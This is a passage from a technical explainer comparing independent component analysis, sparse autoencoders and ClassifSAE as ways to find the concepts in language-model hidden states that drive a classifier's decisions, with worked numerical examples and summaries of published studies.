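Kurtosis is a fragile measure in practice because the fourth power gives extreme values so much weight. In a sample of 1,000, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the average of y⁴, which is only 3 for a Gaussian. Negentropy doesn't have this problem but is hard to compute. FastICA approximates it by

J(y) ∝ [average of G(y) − average of G(ν)]²,

where ν is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. A common choice is G(y) = log cosh y, which grows roughly in proportion to y when y is large. The value of 10 adds less than 0.01 to its average. In the news example, the average of G is 0.28 for a pure source, 0.34 for the equal mix and 0.37 for a Gaussian, so the pure source again stands out most.

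To find one direction w in the whitened data, FastICA does the following:

1. Start with a random w of length 1.
2. Replace w with the average of x g(w · x) minus the average of g′(w · x) times w, where g is the derivative of G. For log cosh, g is tanh.
3. Rescale w to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.

This is a fixed-point method because the update leaves the solution's direction unchanged. It can converge quickly. For example, in the kurtosis version, where G(y) = y⁴, the update is equivalent to cubing w's weight on each source and rescaling if both sources have the same kurtosis. A starting direction with weights of 0.8 on "quotation" and 0.6 on "money" moves to (0.92, 0.39), then (0.997, 0.075), then almost exactly (1, 0).

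To find many components, FastICA can run the update on all of them at once and make them orthogonal again after each round, which stops several from converging on the same source. They are orthogonal only in the whitened space. Once the whitening is undone, the concept directions can lie at any angle to each other, unlike PCA directions, which must be orthogonal.

### What ICA determines

In *Independent Component Analysis, a New Concept?* (1994), Pierre Comon set out the conditions under which independent component analysis can recover the sources behind a mixed signal. The sources must be independent, at most one may be Gaussian, and the mixing matrix must be invertible. Any linear map that makes the outputs independent then recovers the sources, except for their order, sign and scale.

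The order of the components is arbitrary because the sum As is the same whichever comes first. PCA ranks its directions by variance, but ICA gives every component a variance of 1, so users need another measure to decide which components matter. The sign is arbitrary because flipping the signs of both s_j and a_j leaves As unchanged. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling one and halving the other leaves As unchanged. Since ICA sets the variance to 1, an activation of 3 means three standard deviations above the average rather than an absolute amount of a concept.

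Concepts in text rarely meet Comon's conditions, since they tend to overlap and may outnumber the hidden state's dimensions. FastICA will still return directions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they match the concepts. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can interpret them.

Each component has a positive and a negative side, and either could represent a concept. Earlier work on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, suggests that usually only one does. Researchers applied ICA to words long before LLMs, for example in *WordICA* (2010). In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test* (2022), Musil and Mareček reported that the components were mostly semantic, nearly binary and interpretable in one direction. They checked this by asking language models to spot a word that didn't belong among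 a component's top words. They also found that multiplying two components picked out words that combined both meanings.

We would expect concepts like "quotation" to be one-sided. Stories with quotations are on the side that reaches 3, and all other stories are on the side that stops at −0.33. But the sign is arbitrary, so the side that is easy to interpret may be the negative one. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore labels each side separately.

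Centring puts zero at a component's average activation, so zero doesn't mean that the concept is absent. In the example, zero lies between "absent" (−0.33) and "present" (3). Setting the "quotation" activation to zero removes 90% of the concept from a story that has a quotation and adds 10% of it to a story that doesn't. For a concept present in half of all texts, the same ablation would remove only half of it. Counting the texts in which a component is active also requires choosing a threshold.

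ICA can return at most as many components as the hidden state has dimensions. Users often choose far fewer (the text-classification benchmark discussed later used 20) and let PCA discard the remaining dimensions during whitening. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this to reduce noise and overfitting. However, PCA keeps the directions with the highest variance, so it may discard a concept that matters to the decision before ICA is applied.

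### Independence or sparsity?

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that ICA's success is due more to sparsity than to independence. Sparsity here means that each source is active in only a few places. They studied FastICA and Infomax, two similar algorithms that neuroscientists use to separate patterns of activity in brain scans.

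Daubechies and colleagues simulated two sources on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each active inside a rectangle. In one test the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid and overlapped on 3%, which made the sources exactly independent. Both algorithms failed to separate them. Both succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, even though the sources were then dependent, because a point inside one rectangle could no longer be inside the other. With rectangles that covered 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded whatever the overlap.

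An experiment with three people had a similar result. The participants watched two flashing wedges, and the researchers varied the overlap between the wedges to control whether the resulting brain patterns should be independent. This made little difference to how well the analysis separated the patterns. Separation usually improved when the analysis included more of the surrounding brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the area analyzed.

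Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the failed simulations had used nearly Gaussian sources. In the test with medium-sized rectangles, the sources' excess kurtosis was only 0.26 and 0.09, and their distributions had two humps, which neither algorithm was set up to handle. A more flexible ICA algorithm separated them. Calhoun and colleagues also tried very large active regions, which are the opposite of sparse but gave a kurtosis of 5.6. FastICA's error was lower with these than with small regions, at 0.018 compared with 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1.

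The reply explains the failures well, but the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A concept present in 90% of texts has the same excess kurtosis as one present in 10%, about 5.1, because both activations are usually at one value and rarely at the other. Calhoun and colleagues are therefore right that FastICA doesn't require sparsity in the ordinary sense, where a concept is usually absent. But FastICA finds rare departures from a common value especially easily, and most concepts in text are usually absent.

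We would therefore expect some overlap with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Liu and Han found that in all three language models they examined, SAE feature directions had higher kurtosis than random directions, although SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis. ICA directions had the highest kurtosis, as expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions.

Moderately common concepts may be harder to find. An on-off concept present in 21% of texts has an excess kurtosis of almost 0. At 25%, the share of each label in a balanced four-category news dataset, it is −0.67. A concept that matches the label "Sports" would therefore give FastICA a much weaker signal than "quotation" in the example above. Real activations vary in strength, so these figures are only a rough guide.

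### Fitting ICA to an LLM

ICA has had a poor reputation for LLMs, and Liu and Han attribute this partly to software that fails on LLM hidden states. A few tokens have hidden states with much larger norms than the rest, and these outliers distort the whitening and slow the search for components. Standard FastICA also accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing, so a few that keep oscillating, out of hundreds, can make it reject the result for a whole layer.

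*ICA Lens* makes three repairs. First, it divides each hidden state by its own length before centring (row normalisation), so that tokens with longer vectors don't count for more. ConceptShap rescales hidden states in the same way. Second, if the strict stopping rule fails, a softer rule accepts the layer once 95% of the components have settled and marks the rest as unstable. Third, if that also fails, the procedure halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

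Liu and Han tested the first two repairs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in its hidden state. They took hidden states from random positions in a general collection of text and fitted each layer separately. The table shows how many of the 12 layers FastICA accepted.

| Hidden states used | Raw, strict rule | Raw, with 95% rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, with 95% rule |
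|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a million hidden states, the two repairs together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations by about a fifth. This is the most favourable comparison for the full procedure. With 100,000 hidden states, the unrepaired method already had 7 accepted layers, and normalisation didn't increase that number. Still, the repaired method did at least as well as the unrepaired one at every sample size.

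Accepting a layer shows only that the algorithm converged, not that it found real structure. With just 1,000 hidden states, 9 layers were accepted, nearly as many as with a million, although 1,000 examples are hardly enough to determine 768 directions reliably. The softer rule also accepts a layer when up to 5% of its components are unstable. People could clearly label what most components in a random sample do, which is better evidence of real structure.

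The repairs have drawbacks. Normalisation discards the length of the hidden state, so anyone who ablates a component must restore the length before running the rest of the model. Refitting with fewer components means that the decoder can no longer reconstruct the hidden state exactly, as it can with a full set. Completeness therefore doesn't help in judging ICA when it uses a full set of components.

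### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component depends on. For each component, they collected tokens where it was strongly active, typically about 20. They fed the model each token alone, then with the one before it, and so on up to 11 tokens. They recorded the length of the shortest passage that returned the component to the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign, as its context length, and averaged this over the examples.

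Components with higher kurtosis needed less context. The rank correlations between the two were between −0.41 and −0.50 in GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. A GPT-2 component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only the token itself. A component for the repetition of an earlier section header had a kurtosis of 23 and needed nearly 8 tokens on average.

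Liu and Han suggest that this is why other researchers have found high-kurtosis SAE features easier to explain. If a single word triggers a feature, that word appears in every top example, but if a feature depends on a whole paragraph, its cause may be far from the token shown. The correlation is only moderate, though. A Qwen component for a memorised string of code had a kurtosis of 184 but often didn't reappear even with 11 tokens.

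The amount of context that components depended on also changed with layer depth. Most components in early layers depended on a single token or a short phrase, while later layers had more components that depended on medium or long passages. The components that depended on the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

This makes kurtosis a questionable way to rank components for text classification. The topic of a news story usually depends on many words, and sorting by kurtosis would tend to put components for individual words and punctuation marks above components for topics. However, Liu and Han fitted their components to tokens throughout ordinary documents. A classifier's hidden state just before its answer already contains information from the whole story, so the pattern could be different there.

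## How sparse autoencoders find concepts

ICA can return at most as many components as the hidden state has dimensions, although a language model may well distinguish more concepts than that. Sparse autoencoders do not have this limit and are usually overcomplete, meaning they have more concept directions than the hidden state has dimensions, often 16 or 32 times as many. They assume sparsity rather than independence, meaning that each hidden state contains only a few of the concepts.

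### Superposition

The case for overcomplete SAEs rests on superposition, the idea that a model can store more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions as long as few of them occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five with the help of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Some features counted for more than others in the training loss.

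When all five features were present in every input, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The four unwanted values are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from each of the five values and then applying the ReLU sets the interference to zero and keeps the first feature positive.

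This fails if the first and third features are present together. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the second direction, so the hidden state looks as if it contained the second feature and neither of the other two. But if each feature is independently present in 10% of inputs, any given pair appears together in only 1%. The benefit of storing three more features outweighs these rare errors.

Features interfere less in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in absolute value, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features tend to get clean directions in such models, while rare ones can be packed together with little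 harm. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

Even if a model does use superposition, the concepts still have to be extracted. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, covers the easier case where the directions are already known. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites the rule that a standard recovery method needs roughly k log(n/k) numbers to identify which k of n possible features are active. For 50 active features out of 32,768, that is about 320 numbers, well below 2,048. An SAE also has to discover the directions.

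### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has one encoder direction w_j and one decoder direction v_j for each of its m features:

z_j = ReLU(w_j · (h − b) + c_j)

ĥ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m

The offset b plays much the same role as the average in PCA. A negative c_j sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed before the feature becomes active. Unlike an ICA component, an SAE feature has only one side, because the ReLU rules out negative activations. An activation of zero means the feature is absent.

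Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m),

averaged over many hidden states. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which makes every unit of activation costly, so that the SAE uses a feature only if it improves the reconstruction enough. The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1. Without that rule, training could avoid the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction.

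The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If a hidden state is exactly 3 times one decoder direction (with b = 0), the correct activation is 3, but the loss (3 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation would be 2.5. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoid this shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero. Users can then choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Gao and colleagues also got better reconstructions than with the L1 penalty for the same number of active features.

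Using the same k for every hidden state is crude, since some presumably contain more concepts than others. The variant in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, averaging k per hidden state, so some hidden states can have more than k and others fewer. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

### A small forward pass

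Take a hidden state h = (2.6, 0.8), an offset of b = 0 and an SAE with four features.

| SAE feature | Encoder w | Bias c | w · h + c | Activation | Decoder v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0) |
| Olympics | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| diplomacy | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| stock prices | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, −1) |

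The decoder adds 2.0 × (1, 0), 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and 0.3 × (0, −1) to get ĥ = (2.6, 0.5). The squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.33, so the total loss is 0.42.

With k = 2, the TopK rule keeps only the "basketball" and "Olympics" activations and removes the weak "stock prices" activation, which was interference. The reconstruction is then exactly (2.6, 0.8). With k = 1, the rule also removes "Olympics", and the squared error rises to 1.

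The example also shows why the encoder and decoder directions differ. The decoder directions for "basketball" and "Olympics" overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. If the encoder used those same directions, it would return 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2.0 and 1.0, because it would count the overlap twice.

### Dead features

When a feature's activation is zero, it has no effect on the reconstruction, so training can't use that hidden state to improve the feature. Some features, called dead features, stop activating on any input and stay inactive permanently. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without preventive measures, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

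They used two remedies for dead features. First, they initialised each encoder direction to match its decoder direction. Second, they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct h − ĥ, the part of the hidden state that the active features failed to reconstruct. This gives the dead features a training signal. In an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, only 7% of the features were dead at the end of training.

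### From general text to one decision

Researchers usually train an SAE on hidden states from a very large amount of general text, such as the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 SAE. Few people can afford to do this for every model, so laboratories publish their SAEs. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its SAEs have between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. Almost all of these SAEs have a negligible number of dead features.

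Next, a language model describes each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A second model can check each description by using it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

The last step is to pick out the few features that bear on the decision. The Qwen team did this for toxic language. They took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, counted how often each feature was active in each group, and kept the features with the largest differences. They then classified a new text as toxic if any of these features was active anywhere in it. For English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 (1 is perfect) in both models they tested, and using more than a handful of features helped little. The score comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, so it is probably slightly too high.

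However, features that detect toxicity well don't necessarily explain a model's decision about toxicity. The Qwen team chose features that match the texts' labels, and only ablation could show whether the model uses those features to reach its own answer.

Plain SAE training doesn't use the model's decision. The loss compares the hidden state with its reconstruction and includes neither labels nor f₂, the rest of the model. Features can be selected for their relevance to the decision afterwards, but only from those the SAE happened to learn. Published SAEs are also trained for particular models. All but one of the models in Qwen-Scope are base models, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers SAEs for instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Fine-tuning a model to sort news changes its hidden states, so a published SAE may no longer describe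 them well.

### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same data can differ in many of their features, although they should find the same ones if SAEs find the concepts that a model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random initialization. It matches the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counts a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and in a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

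Many of the unshared features had descriptions that predicted their activations well, so a single SAE misses some concepts that people could have understood. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the hidden state rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer). Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The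 unstable features also responded more often to superficial things such as word fragments and punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues trace much of the instability to an ambiguity like the one that whitening leaves in ICA. When several concepts lie in the same plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and the starting numbers determine which set it learns. In artificial data with 20 features confined to a plane, SAEs found the plane but not the individual features, which reappeared in only about 25% of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the space. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

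The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table gives results for SAEs with about 60 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction captures.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
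| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty has fallen out of favour because it reconstructs less well, but its features are far more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose also found them more reproducible. Longer training doesn't solve the problem for TopK, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Pooling features from several runs works better. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

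### Splitting, merging and absorption

The number of features, which the user chooses, also affects how finely an SAE divides concepts. In a small SAE, one feature may respond to all text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE can have separate features for the letters, the digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see what they added. Some features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Others mostly duplicated features the smaller SAEs already had, and reduced the error only when the researchers removed those existing features.

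But larger SAEs also merge concepts that ought to be separate. Suppose a model stores "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Two features can reconstruct a blue square with activations of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature can do so with an activation of 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough SAE may learn nine combinations instead of six basic concepts. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE by training a second SAE on its decoder directions. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

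Absorption is a related fault that matters more for explaining decisions. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli et al., 2026) describes a feature that should respond to every word beginning with S but responds only to the short ones, because more specific features respond to the rest instead. A news SAE could have the same problem with "sport". Every basketball story is also a sports story, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by including the sport direction in its "basketball" feature and leaving "sport" off. Ablating "sport" would then not change the model's decision about the Lithuania story, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had not used the fact that the story was about sport.

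Narayanaswamy and colleagues try to prevent this by replacing 30% of the input tokens with "..." during training, which breaks up words that usually occur together. With 20 active features, a score for freedom from absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 out of 100 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. The gain shrank with more active features, and on Gemma masking slightly lowered the score at 80 and 160. Classifiers built on the SAE features also performed better on unfamiliar data, though not as well as classifiers that used the hidden states directly. Masking seems to bring a modest improvement for little extra effort.

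Another proposal is to reduce the overlap between decoder directions. If "basketball" and "Olympics" have a dot product of 0.6, adding 1 unit of "basketball" to the hidden state also raises its dot product with "Olympics" by 0.6, so it is hard to change one concept alone. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions. In one test, they swapped a feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". Gemma 2 2B then solved a word problem about Aquaman instead of Mike and still got the right answer. However, they had also fine-tuned Gemma to work with the SAE inserted in it, so this doesn't explain the decisions of the original model. It may still be a good way to build a model whose concepts people can edit.

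### Can random directions do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the usual tests can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. They first built artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each state. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

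This test was demanding because the hidden states had only roughly 100 numbers, about what the rule from compressed sensing says is needed for 20 active features out of 3,200. Real SAEs may have a larger margin. But the task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. Even then, the other three recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct hidden states well with the wrong concepts.

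Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The restricted SAEs did almost as well. Their descriptions predicted activations with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of editing single facts, such as changing the country a city belongs to without changing its language, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

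The directions in this comparison were only partly random, because training could still move them a long way. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting point. Unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixed random decoders did worse. Their explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62. Even so, a fixed decoder matched a trained one in a test of how well single features detect known concepts. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit any concept by chance.

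Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. Stability across seeds may be a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Descriptions of the features could still score well, but hardly any features were stable.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, and the part it leaves out could decide the answer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that published SAEs with about 16,000 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B left 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 active features per token, and 19% with about 76. If the difference between World and Sports accounts for 2% of the variance, an SAE could lose it completely and still explain up to 98% of the variance.

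The apparent damage also depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced a hidden state in GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 98.2% of its performance on a common scale. Zero on that scale is the performance with a hidden state of all zeros, which is a very weak baseline. By their own measure, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

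For a classifier, recovery accuracy is a more direct check. If the label stays the same when ĥ replaces h, ĥ probably retains enough of the relevant information, though the replacement might still harm other uses of the model.

### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE, a task-supervised TopK SAE with k = 10, to bring the decision into SAE training. Unlike in the usual procedure, they train it from scratch on the classification dataset, using only the hidden state from which the model produces its answer to each text. This requires far less data. Their news dataset has 120,000 training texts, and training runs through 10 million hidden states, counting repeats, so it uses each text about 83 times.

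For Pythia-1B the SAE has 4,096 features, twice the number of dimensions. Le Bail and colleagues set aside a small group of these, z_class, to hold the concepts that matter for the decision. In their main experiments it has 20 members. The remaining features help to reconstruct everything else. Training minimises

0.01 × L_SAE + 1 × L_class + 0.01 × L_sparse.

L_SAE is the reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the batch average, plus an auxiliary loss against dead features.

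L_class trains a linear classifier, together with the SAE, to predict the label that the language model predicted, whether or not it was correct. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. The classifier's only input is the activations in z_class, so training has to move the information about the decision into those few features.

L_sparse penalises features that are active in too many texts. Le Bail and colleagues found that when an SAE is trained repeatedly on the same texts, some features become active in a large share of them and tend to rise and fall together. They therefore set a target for each feature to be active in at most 10% of the texts in a batch. With batches of 500 texts, the loss ignores each feature's 50 largest activations and adds up the rest. If a feature is active in 60 texts and its ten smallest activations are 0.2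 each, it adds 2 to the loss.

As a side effect, the limit probably helps to stop the classifier from turning each label into a single concept, which would explain nothing. A quarter of the news stories are about sport, so a feature that meant "Sports" would exceed the limit and incur a penalty, while several narrower features, such as "basketball" and "Olympics", would not.

The weights make the decision much more important than the reconstruction, at least early in training. An SAE that reconstructs no better than the batch average adds only 0.01 to the total loss through its reconstruction error, while a classifier that guesses among four equally likely labels adds 1.39. So z_class may contain information that predicts the label but that the language model doesn't use, the same problem that Zhao and colleagues found in ConceptShap. ConceptShap passes its reconstructions through f₂ during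 training, whereas ClassifSAE trains without running the language model. This makes training faster, but ablations are needed afterward to test whether the concepts have any effect.

### Which part does what

Le Bail and colleagues tested the two additions, the joint classifier and the limit on active texts, by training SAEs on Pythia-1B and the news dataset with neither, with each alone, and with both. When they left out the joint classifier, they used a logistic regression to choose the features for z_class after training.

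They measured each concept's causal effect by ablating it in the texts where it was active and calculating the resulting total variation distance. They measured coherence with ConceptSim, the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, computed with a separate sentence encoder.

The joint classifier increased the causal effect substantially. The limit on active texts improved coherence at every SAE size tested. An SAE with neither addition did worst on both measures. The limit alone gave the highest coherence, but the two additions together gave the best balance of causal effect, coherence and recovery accuracy.

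The first result makes sense because a plain SAE can spread information about the decision over hundreds of features, so removing one of the 20 that the regression picks changes little. The joint classifier gathers that information in z_class and leaves little room for duplicates. Part of the gain in coherence is automatic, because a concept that is active in 40% of a balanced news dataset has to include stories from at least two categories, and those stories will be less alike than stories in a narrower group. The study covers only one model and one dataset, with a single random seed. Because SAE features vary so much between seeds, a second run would be useful to see how many of the 20 concepts reappear.

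The researchers also varied the total number of features from 512 to 4,096. With the joint classifier, concepts from larger SAEs had a clearly greater causal effect. But the concepts were still competitive at 512 features, a quarter of the number of dimensions. An SAE that small can't be overcomplete, so sorting news into four categories doesn't seem to depend much on superposition.

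## What the three methods assume, compared on one small example

The differences between the methods are easiest to see when we know the right answer. Suppose a model stores three concepts in a hidden state of only two numbers: "sport" along (1, 0), "business" along (0, 1) and "country name" along (−0.71, −0.71). Each concept is present in 10% of texts, independently of the others and always with strength 1. The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, and the model answers Sports if the first coordinate is above 0.5.

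| Concepts present | Share of texts | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.9% | (0, 0) | other |
| sport | 8.1% | (1, 0) | Sports |
| business | 8.1% | (0, 1) | other |
| country name | 8.1% | (−0.71, −0.71) | other |
| sport, business | 0.9% | (1, 1) | Sports |
| sport, country name | 0.9% | (0.29, −0.71) | other |
| business, country name | 0.9% | (−0.71, 0.29) | other |
| all three | 0.1% | (0.29, 0.29) | other |

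The model therefore answers Sports for the 9% of texts that contain sport but no country name. A text with both is a simplified version of the basketball story about Lithuania. The country name lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0.29, and the model gives a different answer. A good explanation of that answer would mention both concepts.

### What each method returns

ConceptShap needs only one concept here, the direction (1, 0). With a threshold of 0.3, its activation is 1 for every text that the model labels Sports and 0 for every other text, so completeness is 1 if we use the model's own answers as the labels. The activation stands for "sport without a country name", because it is 0 for a text with sport and a country name, where 0.29 is below the threshold. Someone who asked why the model didn't label such a text Sports would see no active concept. A second concept couldn't raise completeness,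 so the completeness term doesn't reward separating sport from country names.

Directions other than (1, 0) are also complete, which is a mild form of the remixing problem. If we rotate (1, 0) by up to 45 degrees towards business, or up to about 22 degrees the other way, every Sports text still has a higher activation than every other text.

The example leaves out ConceptShap's rescaling of hidden states to length 1. Rescaling would turn both (1, 1) and (0.29, 0.29) into (0.71, 0.71), although the model labels only (1, 1) as Sports. The state (0, 0) couldn't be rescaled.

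ICA can return at most two components, because the hidden state has two dimensions. Maximising kurtosis gives these activations, before centring and scaling:

| | Sport | Business | Country name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| Component 2 | −0.15 | 0.85 | −0.50 |

The two components are recognisably sport and business, but neither represents only that concept. Country name has no component of its own and appears on the negative side of both. A person who labelled each side separately might work this out. Together the two components reconstruct every hidden state exactly, as a full set of components always does.

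An SAE with three features can use the three true directions. If only one feature may be active at a time, it reconstructs the 97.2% of texts that contain at most one concept. Training would tilt the directions by a few degrees to reduce the error on the other texts. The SAE is the only one of the three methods that gives each concept its own direction here. However, it doesn't show that business is irrelevant to the answer, because its loss counts an error in the second coordinate as much as an error in the first.

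Ablating the SAE's concepts would correctly show that sport matters and business doesn't, but it would also wrongly show that country name doesn't matter. When sport and country name occur together, each has a dot product of 0.29 with the hidden state. The SAE keeps one of them at that strength and drops the other. If it keeps country name, ablating it gives (0, 0), which the model still doesn't label Sports. But removing the country name from the model's own hidden state would change the label to Sports. The SAE therefore gives a wrong explanation of why the model doesn't label these texts Sports, even though it preserves the label for at least 99.1% of all texts.

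The one-at-a-time limit matters because the three directions overlap. Miller and colleagues point out that the overlap determines how sparse the activations must be for the decomposition to be unique when there are more directions than dimensions. A standard result guarantees uniqueness if the number of active concepts is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest absolute dot product between two directions. Here μ is 0.71, which gives 1.2, so the guarantee covers only one active concept. For example, the text with all three concepts has the hidden state (0.29, 0.29), which is also 0.29 of sport plus 0.29 of business, a sparser description than the true one.

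### Changing one condition at a time

Without the country name concept, two concepts share two dimensions and all three methods do well. ICA recovers sport and business exactly, an SAE with two features and a small L1 penalty comes very close, and ConceptShap's vector (1, 0) now represents only sport. This case is therefore a fair baseline for showing what happens when the other assumptions fail.

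If sport and business never occur in the same text, each ICA component contains about 6% of the other concept, because ICA requires uncorrelated components. This hardly matters, but the mixing is much worse if the concepts usually occur together. If each is still present in 10% of texts but both are present in 8%, the directions with the highest kurtosis are "sport plus business" and "sport minus business".

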